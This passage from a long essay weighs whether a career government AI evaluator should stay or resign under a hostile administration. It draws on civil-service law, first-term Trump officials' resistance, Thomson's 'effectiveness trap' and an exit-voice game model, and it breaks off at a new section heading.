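The bodies that hear civil servants' complaints have lost much of their independence. Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, in early February 2025. A court order kept Dellinger in his post for a few weeks, during which he tried to get fired probationary staff reinstated. After an appeals court let his dismissal take effect, Dellinger gave up his case, and in April the office dropped its inquiry into the mass firings. From April to October 2025, the Merit Systems Protection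 Board had fewer than the two members it needed to decide appeals, although its administrative judges continued to issue initial decisions.

The board was working again by March 2026, when it decided a case that could weaken protections across the civil service. The Justice Department had fired two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. The board treated them as "inferior officers", a constitutional term for officials below the top rank who exercise significant government authority, and held that neither Congress nor the board could restrict the president's power to remove them. The Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, agreed in June that all its judges would hear the case, and planned to do so in the autumn.

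Later that month, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The next day, the court refused to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' cases against the government (Jarvis, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). The president can now remove members of that board if he dislikes their decisions.

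*Slaughter* concerned agency leaders and did not decide whether a president can dismiss ordinary civil servants in the same way. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that idea in October, in a case brought by Maurene Comey, a dismissed federal prosecutor. Wagner's *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (2026) quotes his warning that the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". George Chuzi, a lawyer for fired employees, argued in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* (2026) that this ruling and one other would help career staff who had received similar dismissal letters. Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reports that another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed in early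 December.

These cases leave an AI evaluator's job security uncertain. She writes reports that nobody has to obey, so a court would probably regard her as an employee rather than an officer, and the board's March decision should not cover her. But CBS News reports that Trump has used Article II to fire ordinary employees too. Unlike Furman's ruling, one from the Federal Circuit would bind the board, and the Supreme Court may well make the final decision. In the meantime, the evaluator has strong rights on paper but could wait years to find out whether they protect her.

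### Paying people to leave

The administration also tried to reduce the workforce by paying people to resign. On 28 January 2025 OPM sent most federal employees an email with the subject line "Fork in the Road". Those who agreed by 6 February to resign could keep full pay and benefits until 30 September, generally while doing little or no work. The offer excluded military personnel, postal workers and staff in immigration enforcement and national security, and agencies could exclude others. A judge briefly paused the programme, and OPM closed it on 12 February after he lifted the pause.

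About 75,000 people accepted. Many agencies then made further offers, and the total reached roughly 154,000 by the summer. Some of these people were on paid leave until the end of the year. OPM's model agreement included a waiver of most legal claims over the employee's departure, and it allowed an agency to refuse to take back someone who changed her mind.

In July 2025, Democratic staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated the programme's cost at $14.8 billion. They assumed that about 200,000 people would take part, so the figure may be too high. It includes pay for people who were not working and leaves out the salaries the government saves later if it does not refill the posts. Those savings are easy to overstate, because some who accepted were probably about to retire or change jobs anyway.

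The offer also went to people the government could not spare. The Treasury's tax inspector general found that by March 2025 the Internal Revenue Service had lost about 11% of its staff through the programme and the probationary dismissals, including about 31% of its revenue agents, who audit tax returns. Managers had little say in who left, and employees with good prospects elsewhere had the most to gain from several months' pay.

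### How job security changes the choice

Staying is useful only for as long as an official keeps her post. Suppose she hopes that a new president will want her expertise in January 2029, about two years away. If she has a 10% chance of losing her job each year, she has an 81% chance of still being there. If the annual risk is 40%, that chance falls to 36%. The option value of staying therefore falls by more than half, even if the change of policy is just as likely.

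An official with insecure tenure also takes a larger risk each time she objects, because her manager can dismiss her without a reason and she may have no outside body to protect her if he retaliates. In spring 2026 the administration also announced plans to make all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information. An official who signs one will need legal advice before she says much in public.

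Threatening to resign gives her no leverage if her employer would gladly pay her to go. The 2025 offer showed that the administration generally wanted staff to leave, but her immediate manager may disagree with the White House. The centre cites a "severe shortage of candidates" in its job advertisement, so a director with a report due might make concessions to keep a good tester. The threat is strongest when the director has the authority to grant what she wants and cannot quickly replace her.

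If an evaluator in her tenth month at the centre objects to a change in the testing programme, her manager can decline to certify her two months later, and she would be unlikely to win an appeal. On an ordinary question of priorities, it makes sense for her to wait until she has the certificate before objecting, and meanwhile to learn the work and keep in touch with other employers. Waiting is harder to defend if someone tells her to remove a true finding from a report. She should then get advice at once and be ready to lose the job.

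Losing the post might not harm her much. She has little invested in a government career, and her knowledge of the private sector is recent. The centre may also pay less than an AI company would. An official in this position has weak legal protection but can often risk acting as though it were stronger.

An evaluator with ten years' service must have begun elsewhere in government, since the centre has existed only since 2023. If she still has a permanent competitive-service post, her manager cannot dismiss her simply for objecting. She can put her concerns in writing, stay through several changes of director and contest a dismissal. She is therefore better placed than the newcomer to raise a difficult issue, and may be able to raise it on the newcomer's behalf.

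She also has more to lose. She may have a pension that grows with each year of service, a family settled near the office and skills best suited to government work. Her superiors can still abolish her post or give her dull assignments. She should be particularly careful about promotion. Moving from testing to one of the senior policy adviser posts on the June list would give her more access to decisions but remove her right to an outside appeal. A fixed-term post at the centre could also cost her permanent status, so she should ask for written confirmation of her right to return before accepting one.

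## Judging what staying can achieve: the first Trump administration

An official who is fairly sure of keeping her post still has to judge whether she could change anything by staying. The first Trump administration, from 2017 to 2021, is the best recent American test of this, because commentators made predictions before it began and investigators later questioned many of the officials who had tried to restrain the president.

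### The advice of November 2016

Within days of the 2016 election, Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, argued that responsible Republicans had a moral duty to accept posts under Trump. Kathleen Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, quotes his prediction that experienced appointees would reduce the danger Trump posed, while "hacks and sycophants" would magnify it. Hennessey (2016), a former National Security Agency lawyer, agreed in *The Duty To Serve in Trump's America?*. Before the election she had thought political appointees should not lend Trump their names, but the day after it she wrote that no legal safeguard against abuse mattered as much as having principled people in government.

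In *Reflections on Service in a Trump Administration*, Wittes (2016) wanted career lawyers at the Justice Department to stay but advised most people to refuse political posts. He thought the lawyers' replacements would probably have fewer scruples, and that resigning over an illegal order would have more effect than resigning in anticipation of one. He made an exception to his advice on political posts for people who had enough public standing to push back, could get a promise that nobody would ask their department to do anything terrible, and were ready to resign publicly within three months. He named James Mattis, a retired general, as someone whose threat to resign might make Trump reconsider. He expected few people to qualify, and didn't expect them to last long.

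Eliot Cohen, who had served in George W. Bush's State Department and helped organise Republican letters against Trump, encouraged young conservatives on 10 November to volunteer for the administration, with undated resignation letters ready, but told them on the 15th to stay away. He recalled in an interview with Harshaw, in *Can Republican Intellectuals Survive the Age of Trump?*, that an acquaintance had asked him to suggest names for the administration, then responded to one suggestion with "a remarkably hostile rant". By February 2017 he was advising people to avoid the White House but not the Defense Department, according to Carnegie Council's *A "Chaotic" White House, and the U.S. Role in Asia* (2017).

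The political scientist Daniel Drezner warned that anyone who served would help to legitimise the administration. The legal philosopher David Luban thought that if Trump turned to authoritarian rule, officials who hoped to restrain him would end up submitting to him.

The record should contain harmful acts that officials prevented if Douthat and Hennessey were right, and cases of officials excusing or helping with such acts if Cohen and Luban were right. Drezner's warning is harder to test, because nobody can measure how much respectability a general lent to the cabinet. The administration also turned away most of the Republicans this advice applied to. A later Washington Post count, cited by Newsday, found that only one of the 149 people who had signed the Republican letters was working for Trump.

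### Orders that aides did not carry out

The most detailed evidence comes from special counsel Robert Mueller's *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (2019). Mueller also investigated Trump's attempts to influence the inquiry, and concluded that they mostly failed, largely because the people around Trump "declined to carry out orders or accede to his requests".

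On 17 June 2017 Trump called Don McGahn, the White House counsel, at home. He told McGahn to tell Rod Rosenstein, who was supervising the inquiry, that Mueller had conflicts of interest and had to go. McGahn did not pass on the order and decided he would rather resign. He feared a repeat of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general resigned instead of firing the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

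McGahn stayed in his job and did not tell Trump that he was ready to resign. When the press reported the order the following January, Trump pressed him to write a record denying it and told another aide that he might have to get rid of McGahn if he refused. McGahn refused. He left in October 2018, but nobody had carried out the order by the time Mueller completed his report the following March, 21 months after the call.

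Reince Priebus, the chief of staff, used delay and persuasion to keep the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, in office. In July 2017 Trump told Priebus to get Sessions to resign immediately. According to WHYY's *Meet the people in Trump’s orbit who the Mueller report says ignored*, Priebus said he would, although he did not intend to, and talked to McGahn about both of them resigning. He then called Trump and warned that Rosenstein and another senior official would probably follow Sessions out, leaving the president unable to get replacements confirmed. Trump agreed to wait until after the Sunday political programmes and dropped the demand by the end of the weekend. Sessions stayed for another 16 months. Trump forced him out the day after the 2018 midterm elections, after Mueller had done most of his work.

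Several others resisted in smaller ways, as WHYY reports:

| Official | What Trump wanted | What the official did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Comey, FBI director | Leniency towards Michael Flynn, his former national security adviser | Continued the investigation | Trump fired Comey in May 2017, which led to Mueller's appointment |
| Rod Rosenstein, deputy attorney general | A public statement that firing Comey had been Rosenstein's idea | Refused, and said he would tell reporters the truth if they asked | Rosenstein stayed in post and appointed Mueller |
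| Jeff Sessions, attorney general | A reversal of his decision to stay out of the Russia inquiry | Declined repeatedly | Trump attacked him in public and eventually removed him |
| Corey Lewandowski, former campaign manager, and Rick Dearborn, White House official | A message telling Sessions to limit Mueller to future elections | Lewandowski passed the task to Dearborn, who did not follow through | Sessions did not limit the inquiry |
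| Rob Porter, staff secretary | An approach to Rachel Brand, a senior Justice official, about taking over the inquiry | Never contacted her | Brand did not take it over |

This evidence is better than most accounts of resistance inside a government because Mueller could compare witnesses' stories with each other and with notes officials made at the time. Trump denied asking Comey to go easy on Flynn, for instance, but Mueller found substantial evidence that he had. Carrying out some of these requests might have been a crime, which gave the witnesses a reason to emphasise their refusals but may also be why they refused. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) summarised the report as showing that Trump's advisers rarely challenged him and often willingly did his bidding, but sometimes refused when he pushed them close to outright crimes. Douthat and Hennessey had hoped for steadier and broader restraint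 than this.

Cohen's distinction between departments was also a poor guide. McGahn and Priebus worked in the White House, which Cohen had told people to avoid, and their cases are two of the best-documented examples of restraint in the administration.

In 2019 an intelligence officer restrained Trump by supplying facts to people who could act on them. He had learned that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden, and that the White House had put the record of the call on a classified server. Clark recounts that the officer first reported this to a CIA lawyer. He then heard that a White House lawyer who had helped hide the record was among those looking into his report, so he approached a congressional aide, hired a lawyer and went to the intelligence inspector general. His complaint was seven pages long, with the most sensitive details in a separate appendix.

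In September, two days after House committees announced an inquiry, the administration released the military aid it had been withholding from Ukraine. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump and some Republicans in Congress attacked the officer, but the facts he reported had reached people outside the executive branch before his superiors could suppress them. He is a more useful example for a career official than McGahn is, because he did not need the president to listen to him.

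### Mattis at the Defense Department

Mattis met Wittes's test of public standing better than almost anyone. Congress had to pass a waiver before Mattis, a recently retired general, could become defence secretary, and Foreign Affairs' *The Dilemma of Duty Under Trump* counts him among the officers Trump liked to call "my generals". He stayed for nearly two years, longer than Wittes had expected such people to last.

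It is difficult to establish what Mattis prevented. He declined to discuss his time under Trump in his 2019 memoir, and many accounts of his resistance rely on unnamed insiders. Trump himself, however, said in 2020 that he had wanted to kill Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and that Mattis had opposed it. Trump had previously denied considering this. Because he meant the remark as a criticism of Mattis, it is better evidence than the same claim from an admirer. But Trump apparently did not return to the idea after Mattis left, so he may never have been determined to do it.

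On 19 December 2018 Trump announced that he was withdrawing American troops from Syria, and Mattis resigned the next day. His letter defended US alliances and acknowledged that the president was entitled to a defence secretary whose views were closer to his own. Schake (2018), in *The Quiet Integrity Of James Mattis*, thought the letter might have been his most important act in the job. Heffernan (2018) also considered it vital, as a plain statement of America's commitments abroad. If Schake was right, Mattis did more good by leaving than by anything he did in office. Two months later Trump agreed to keep a few hundred troops in Syria, but senators and allied governments had pressed him to, so it is hard to tell what effect the resignation had.

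For a subordinate, resisting a decision to assassinate Assad is very different from resisting a troop withdrawal, because the assassination raised serious legal questions. The withdrawal was lawful, and Trump had promised it to voters, so Mattis was right to argue against it and then resign instead of quietly obstructing it.

Other evidence of restraint shows more clearly what an official felt than what he achieved. In June 2020 police cleared protesters from near the White House, and Trump walked across Lafayette Square with his advisers. Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, drafted a resignation letter accusing the president of using the military to frighten Americans. Carnegie Council's *General Milley's Ethical Dilemma* (2022) describes how he decided not to send it and made it public two years later. The letter is good evidence that Milley was alarmed, but it doesn't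 establish that Trump behaved any better because Milley stayed.

### The threat to resign together

The clearest success came at the end of the administration. After losing the 2020 election, Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his false claim that fraud had decided it. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the department's civil division, was willing to help and had drafted a letter calling on Georgia to consider a last-minute legislative session to review its results, as RealClearBooks' *From Lawfare to Barfare* (2025) notes. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, refused to sign it. Trump then planned to replace Rosen with Clark.

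The three men met Trump and several White House lawyers in the Oval Office on the evening of 3 January 2021. Donoghue had already asked the heads of the department's divisions what they would do, and they had agreed to resign if Trump went ahead. He told Trump this and said many more resignations would follow. Steven Engel, who led the office that advises the government on the law, said he would resign too. He warned that nobody would pay attention to the letter because the resignations would be the story. After about three hours Trump decided to keep Rosen, and the department never sent the letter.

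Much of this account comes from the officials' own testimony to Congress, and they had reputations to protect. But the draft letter and emails about it survive, several witnesses agree about the meeting, and Rosen was still in charge the next morning. The officials needed to hold out for only 17 days, until Joe Biden took office, so Trump had little time to try again. He did not give up on the election, though, and three days after the meeting his supporters attacked the Capitol.

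A similar threat had worked in March 2004. The Justice Department's leaders prepared to resign if President Bush renewed a surveillance programme they considered illegal, and he changed it. Clark, whose study also covers more than a hundred officials who resigned on principle under Trump, argues that officials who threaten to resign together can gain room for manoeuvre that none of them would have alone. In both cases the officials were senior people whose departure the public would notice, and the president had something to lose if they left.

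### What would have happened without them

Dorf on Law's *Imagine Being a Lawyer for the Trump Administration* (2020) argues that nobody can know whether officials who stayed did enough good to outweigh their compromises, because nobody can rerun events without those officials. That is true of a whole career in government, but there is sometimes good evidence about how a replacement would have handled a particular order.

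In January 2021 Jeffrey Clark was ready to take over as the replacement. He had written the letter and wanted to send it, so the replacement effect was unusually large. The letter might still have failed to change the result, because Georgia's governor had already refused to call a special session and courts had rejected the campaign's lawsuits. But it would have put the Justice Department's authority behind a false claim just before Congress met to count the electoral votes.

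McGahn's effect is less certain. When Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general refused to fire the Watergate prosecutor, the next official in line, Robert Bork, did it the same night. Trump could have dismissed McGahn and called Rosenstein himself, though Rosenstein might also have refused. Since Trump never gave the order to fire Mueller directly to anyone who could carry it out, he may have been reluctant to take responsibility for it. If so, McGahn prevented a firing that a more obedient counsel would have brought about.

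Erica Newland, a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, worked in an office whose job was to make the president's orders lawful. She believed at the time that narrowing the orders reduced the damage, but later concluded that careful drafting had made them easier to defend in court and that her efforts had made matters worse. Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries became narrower and more technical with each version, and the Supreme Court upheld the third. Newland's account supports Luban's fear that good officials would end up assisting policies they opposed.

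Newland argued that lawyers like her should have refused to serve, because less able replacements would have lost more cases. The Dispatch replied that plenty of talented conservative lawyers would have taken the jobs, and that even the best lawyers cannot persuade a court to accept a worthless case. The Dispatch's first point seems right, at least for a department that could recruit from the country's leading law schools. But if so many replacements were willing, Newland's staying probably made little difference either, beyond whatever she managed to cut from a draft. An AI evaluator has a similar problem if she corrects the errors in a report that her superiors intend to use misleadingly, because her corrections make the report more persuasive as well as more accurate.

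Wittes had hoped that career officials would preserve skills and institutional memory for the next government. Drezner (2019) argued in *Present at the destruction* that the administration had weakened the foreign policy bureaucracy enough to make rebuilding difficult. Officials who stayed may have slowed this decline, but they did not prevent it.

### Whether restraint produced a more obedient second administration

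Some critics believe that officials did harm by successfully restraining Trump in his first term. The Anchorage Daily News observed that aides who refused to carry out orders protected the president by keeping him from acts that might have ended his presidency. Voters then judged him on a presidency that his staff had made safer than he intended. The Bulwark's *A Time to Speak* argued before the 2020 election that people who had served for good reasons had a duty to tell the public what Trump had done and tried to do. An anonymous official had written in a newspaper in 2018 that colleagues were working against parts of the president's agenda, but this gave voters little they could check and gave Trump a reason to look for disloyal staff.

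The complaint about secrecy is strongest for 2017, when the public didn't know about the order to remove Mueller, and much weaker for later years. Mueller's report came out 18 months before the 2020 election, and the officials who met Trump on 3 January 2021 described the meeting in televised hearings well before he won again in 2024. Voters could read about the harm that officials had prevented, but reading about it probably affected them less than living through it would have.

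Critics also argue that Trump's experience with these officials taught him to choose people who would not resist him. Jeffrey Clark's career fits this view. In 2025 Trump picked him to run the White House office that reviews regulations, four years after Clark's colleagues had threatened to resign if he took over their department. Trump's creation of Schedule F late in his first term also fits. More generally, Rudesill (2025) argues in *Executive Autocracy Versus Professional Ethics* that a president seeking autocratic power has to remove professionals whose ethical duties act as a check on him, or win their acquiescence.

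But Trump had other reasons to want loyal staff. In an interview with PBS, the commentator David French pointed to Trump's resentment at having been prosecuted while out of office. As Cohen discovered, the administration had also been hostile to its Republican critics since 2016, before any official had a chance to obstruct it. Resistance in the first term probably strengthened a preference Trump already had, and four years out of power gave his allies time to act on it. There is much better evidence about particular appointments than about how the White House chose between candidates.

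Defenders of the first-term officials can reply that the harms those officials prevented matter regardless of what happened later. Mueller finished his investigation, and the Justice Department did not endorse a false account of the election. McGahn could not have known in 2017 that Trump would lose one election and win the next. If McGahn had obeyed, Trump would have learned that such orders worked, which is unlikely to have made him more cautious in a second term.

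Events in September 2025 suggest that officials who resisted could by then achieve much less. Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, doubted there was enough evidence to charge people Trump wanted prosecuted, and he left under pressure from the president. Within a week his successor, Lindsey Halligan, who had no experience as a prosecutor, obtained an indictment against James Comey. Siebert's resistance had delayed the indictment by days, whereas McGahn's had protected Mueller for 21 months. A judge stopped the prosecution in November, dismissing the case because the government had appointed Halligan unlawfully.

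Executive Functions' *How Should a DOJ Political Appointee Think About a Trump-Weaponized DOJ?* considers whether political appointees at the Justice Department should stay. One argument for staying is that a worse person would take the job, which the article calls potentially sound but prone to self-delusion. An appointee who relies on this argument needs some evidence that she can still delay a bad decision for longer than it takes to replace her. Another argument is that the Constitution gives the president, not his appointees, the final say over how the executive branch interprets the law, but an appointee who accepts this has little ground for blocking the president's orders.

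## Noticing when an insider no longer has influence

An official can keep her job long after her superiors have stopped listening to her. Erik Siebert knew he had lost his influence because the president pushed him out. More often, nobody tells the official, and she goes on attending meetings and giving advice that changes nothing.

### The "favorite dove"

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department from 1961 to 1964 and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America. He came to doubt the Vietnam War while helping to run it. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked how able and decent people had produced such a policy. Part of his answer was that the government kept its doubters and made them harmless, which he called the "domestication of dissenters".

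Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate, and from time to time they asked him to argue against the war as it escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, while the others felt good about having heard both sides. They still went ahead with the escalation. Thomson had heard that President Johnson greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". He admitted that he himself had enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove".

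Doubters also spent much of their time defending the policy to the public, since their superiors thought they would be good at calming its critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days drafting replies to critical letters and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet, *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

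Thomson's best-known idea is the effectiveness trap. An official's effectiveness is her reputation as someone worth consulting, which she can damage by objecting too often. She therefore gives way on one issue so that people will listen to her on the next, but then she faces the same choice again. Thomson saw even rich and famous men, whose place in history was secure, keep quiet for fear of losing their access to power. The trap also discourages resignation, because an official who leaves gives up even a small chance of preventing something bad. He thought officials in Washington were especially reluctant to resign because they have no seat in parliament to return to.

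Thomson was describing an argument his own side had lost, and he acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Reinstein's (2018) dissertation on intelligence and Vietnam policy supports Thomson's view that the doubters' evidence counted for little. Reinstein argued that Kennedy, Johnson and most of their top advisers used intelligence to confirm what they already believed and filtered out analyses suggesting that the United States could not win.

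*No Good Choices*, a study by one of Johnson's former aides, explains his decisions mainly by his passion for his domestic programme. If that is right, Johnson could have fully understood Ball's argument and still rejected it. An official who loses after a real hearing may simply have been on the weaker side of a decision that was the president's to make. She has lost influence when her arguments can no longer affect the result.

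### Hirschman on why they stayed

Drawing on Thomson's article, Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that he thought the role of official dissenter made a person's views predictable, so colleagues could discount them before she spoke. He also thought that by agreeing to remain on the team, the dissenter had given up her strongest leverage, the threat to resign in protest.

He found it odd that officials were reluctant to resign in a country built by immigrants who had left other places. He thought this was partly because Americans saw their country as the best one to have reached, so officials could no more imagine breaking with its government than most citizens could imagine emigrating.

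Hirschman nevertheless offered a qualified defence of the people who stayed. Because a nuclear power can do enormous harm, it is useful to have some sensible officials inside when a crisis breaks out. He thought even some spinelessness could be useful for this reason, although he suspected that the government of the time had too much of it. His defence works only if the official still has influence when the crisis comes and is willing to use it, and years of giving way make both less likely.

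### When an objection should work

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models Hirschman's problem as a game between a citizen and a government. Here, the citizen can be an AI evaluator and the government her superiors. Before the game begins, the government has taken away something she values, such as a test she considers essential. What it took is worth 1 to each side.

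The evaluator moves first. She can leave, object, or stay and say nothing, which the paper calls loyalty. If she objects, the government either gives way or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

The model also includes *E*, what leaving is worth to her, compared with zero for staying under the new policy; *L*, what keeping her is worth to the government; and *c*, what she loses by objecting. Because the model treats her superiors as a single player, *L* has to measure what keeping her is worth to whoever makes the decision.

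| Outcome | Evaluator receives | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She objects and the government gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She objects, the government ignores her and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She objects, the government ignores her and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

To solve the game, we start from the end. Once the government has ignored her, objecting has already done her whatever harm it will, so she leaves only if *E* is greater than zero. The government knows this, so if she would stay anyway, it ignores her, however valuable she is. It then keeps both the policy and the evaluator, which is worth 1 + *L*, while giving way would bring it only *L*.

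If she would leave, the government gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving way, so it gives way only if *L* is greater than 1. If it would give way, she objects when 1 − *c* is at least *E*, and otherwise leaves for something better. An objection therefore succeeds only if she would really leave and the government values keeping her more than it values the disputed policy.

Suppose an evaluator is the only person who can run a test her director badly needs. His payoff is 3 if she stays and 1 if she leaves. Leaving is worth 0.4 to her, and objecting lowers her payoff by 0.2. If he ignores her objection, she will leave, so he restores the test and she ends up with 0.8. But if a pension and a settled family make leaving worth −0.5 to her, he can ignore her without losing her, even though she is just as hard to replace.

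Suppose the government wants an official gone. Clark and colleagues assume that *L*, the value to the government of her staying, is positive, but the same reasoning works if it is negative. If the government gave way, it would lose the policy and keep someone it didn't want. It therefore ignores her however good her other job offers are, and she would do better to leave without the trouble of objecting. The Justice Department officials who threatened to resign together in January 2021 were in a much stronger position, because Trump believed they would go and had reason to fear the result.

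The game also helps explain George Ball's position. His presence helped the administration by making the debate look fair, so *L* may have been quite large. But he kept taking part in that debate until he left in the autumn of 1966, and his colleagues had little reason to expect him to leave sooner. Even if they had expected it, they might have cared more about the war than about keeping him.

In this version of the game both sides know all the values, so nobody objects unless it will work. Clark and colleagues also consider what happens when the two sides have to guess. An evaluator may object because she believes the government needs her, and learn from its response that it doesn't. If the government is unsure whether she would leave, it may give way to be safe, even if she would have stayed. An official who can't leave should therefore avoid telling her superiors that.

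In the paper's extended version, the government decides at the start whether to try to take anything from the official. If it needs her and knows she could leave, it does not try. An influential official may therefore have very few victories to point to, because her superiors never propose what they know she would resist. But a year with few victories could equally mean that they have stopped caring what she thinks, so she needs other evidence to tell whether she still has influence.

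The model leaves out objections that work because they give the listener new information. A director who wants accurate results will probably listen to an official who tells him that a test is giving false ones, whether or not she could leave. The model fits better when both sides know the facts and want different things, as often happens under a hostile administration. Clark and colleagues also point out that a government giving way is not inherently good, since the person objecting may be defending an unfair advantage.

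### Evidence on officials out of step with the government

Whichever party wins the presidency, more than a quarter of federal employees identify with the other one. Ryu and Chang (2016), in *Accountability, Political Views, and Bureaucratic Behavior*, cite 2010 Gallup figures showing that 27% of unionized federal employees called themselves Republicans and 40% Democrats. Among non-union employees, 33% called themselves Republicans and 29% Democrats.

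Ryu and Chang suggest that an official's behaviour depends on whether she shares her superiors' politics and whether she feels answerable to them or to the public. They take the second distinction from a debate around 1940 between two political scientists. Herman Finer thought that officials should obey elected representatives, while Carl Friedrich thought that they should also follow professional standards and their own reading of public opinion. In Finer's view, an evaluator whose superiors overrule her on policy has no grievance. Ryu and Chang's paper is theoretical and does not test how officials behave.

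The best-known test is *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu. They matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then compared government contracts overseen by the same officer before and after the presidency changed party. They compared each officer with himself or herself because a simple comparison of Democrats with Republicans could have picked up other differences between them.

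When an officer and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns were about 8% larger than average. That is a modest effect. An overrun of 10%, for example, would become 10.8%. Spenkuch and his colleagues thought the likely reason was morale, with officers putting less effort into a mission they no longer shared. They also found that political appointees came and went with each administration, while career officials showed no such pattern.

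These results are weak evidence about influence on policy. Researchers can measure a contracting officer's work in dollars, but a senior policy official mostly produces advice. The study also could not show whether anyone had stopped listening to the officers. Party registration is a crude measure of whether someone disagrees with a particular policy, since a Republican evaluator may strongly oppose a Republican government's policy on AI testing. The finding is still a useful warning to someone who stays on unhappily. Her work may get slightly worse without her noticing, which would give her superiors a fair reason to consult her less.

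### Who is in the room

Dean Ball was a senior AI adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until the summer of 2025, and the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. He supported its aims. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that job titles below the most senior rank mattered much less than he had expected. He said influence depended on who was in the room and who knew a discussion was happening. People invited him because they thought he would say something useful, and he visited agencies in person to build those relationships.

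He had a lot of power over the plan because he "held the pen". When two agencies wanted different wording, he decided between them. He also chose what each agency saw. White House offices got the whole plan about a month in advance, but agencies saw only the passages that concerned them until the last minute. He wanted to prevent leaks and delays, including long comments from some "grumpy" career official he did not know.

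He had experienced similar treatment from the other side. He complained of memos that gave him two hours to approve a recommendation and left out most of the background, and he took them as proof of a "deep state". He also said that officials sometimes classify a discussion to limit who can join. An evaluator without the right clearance may never learn that a meeting on her subject took place.

### Signs of lost influence

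Missing a meeting means little by itself. Thomson noticed that as an issue became more sensitive, senior generalists took it over from the specialists. Some papers were supposedly too sensitive for the specialists even to check. The evaluator should find out who went in the official's place. If nobody with technical knowledge was there, the issue has probably moved above her whole unit. If a more agreeable colleague with similar expertise was there, she has more reason to worry. In Thomson's time, energetic "can-do guys" replaced experts who had become pessimistic about the war.

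A late or incomplete draft is also ambiguous. Most agencies saw only part of the Action Plan, so seeing only part of it did not show that an official had been singled out. She would have learned more by asking whether her comments could still change the text. An official who gets a few hours to review a finished document, with no background and no time to consult anyone, can do little more than correct minor errors. If this happens repeatedly while colleagues of the same rank see early drafts, her superiors are probably excluding her on purpose.

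Unanswered advice is stronger evidence of lost influence, and polite praise can be a way of not answering. Chester Bowles, for whom Thomson had worked at the State Department, proposed making all of Southeast Asia neutral. According to The New York Review of Books, his colleagues called the idea "imaginative" and "far-seeing" but premature, and he later held a lesser post. An official who still has influence can expect people to tell her why she is wrong or to change something in response to her advice.

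An insider's advice may also reach the decision-maker in a form that nobody could accept. In the summer of 1964, President Johnson asked his advisers for the widest possible range of options on Vietnam. Thomson recalled that they settled on bombing the North and presented it alongside two "phony" alternatives, which amounted to blowing up the world or running away. An evaluator is in much the same position if she proposes another month of testing and a briefing describes this as a proposal to halt AI development.

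An official whose superiors stop her work from circulating should ask who can still read it. In Saigon, Ambassador Frederick Nolting refused to approve frank cables about the strength of the Viet Cong and the weakness of the South Vietnamese government, so the people in Washington who most needed them never saw them. The pause in the AI testing centre's public reports in 2026 is harder to interpret, because testing continued inside government. An evaluator there could still have had influence if officials read her results and asked about them.

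Requests for help suggest that an official still has influence. In Dean Ball's last two or three weeks, after the Action Plan had been well received, he noticed many more people asking for his office's opinion. An official might compare the questions she receives now with those she received a year ago. Invitations to explain the policy to outsiders are weaker evidence, since Thomson's colleague had plenty of those.

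### Why officials misread their own position

Officials who want to stay have a motive to read these signs generously. In January 1965 Thomson told one of the administration's most senior officials that he was worried about plans to bomb North Vietnam. The official told him not to worry, because a neutral government would first take power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave. After the bombing began, Thomson and others spent months believing that peace talks were at most six months away, which gave them a reason to wait.

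Pride makes it harder to change course. Thomson observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, which grows with each further decision. He was writing about the war's planners, but the same can happen to a dissenter. If she stayed through three bad decisions to influence the fourth, leaving after the fourth means admitting that she may have been wrong to stay through the first three.

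Small successes can mislead her too. An evaluator who persuades her director to accept nine wording changes may feel influential, even though he rejected her objection to withholding the report. It would help to write down important advice when she gives it, along with what she expects her superiors to do without it. Months later, she can ask a colleague with no stake in the matter whether the advice made any difference. If the objections she wins are getting smaller, she may have lost her influence, as Thomson had when he fought over a question mark.

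Officials can also wrongly conclude that they have lost influence. A tired or angry official may mistake a careless omission from an invitation list for deliberate exclusion, and one with a tempting job offer has a reason to conclude that she is useless where she is. Dean Ball left while demand for his office's advice was rising. He thought the remaining work needed people who knew how to get agencies to act, and that he was better at developing and explaining ideas.

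## Dissenting openly while in post: the record of government scientists

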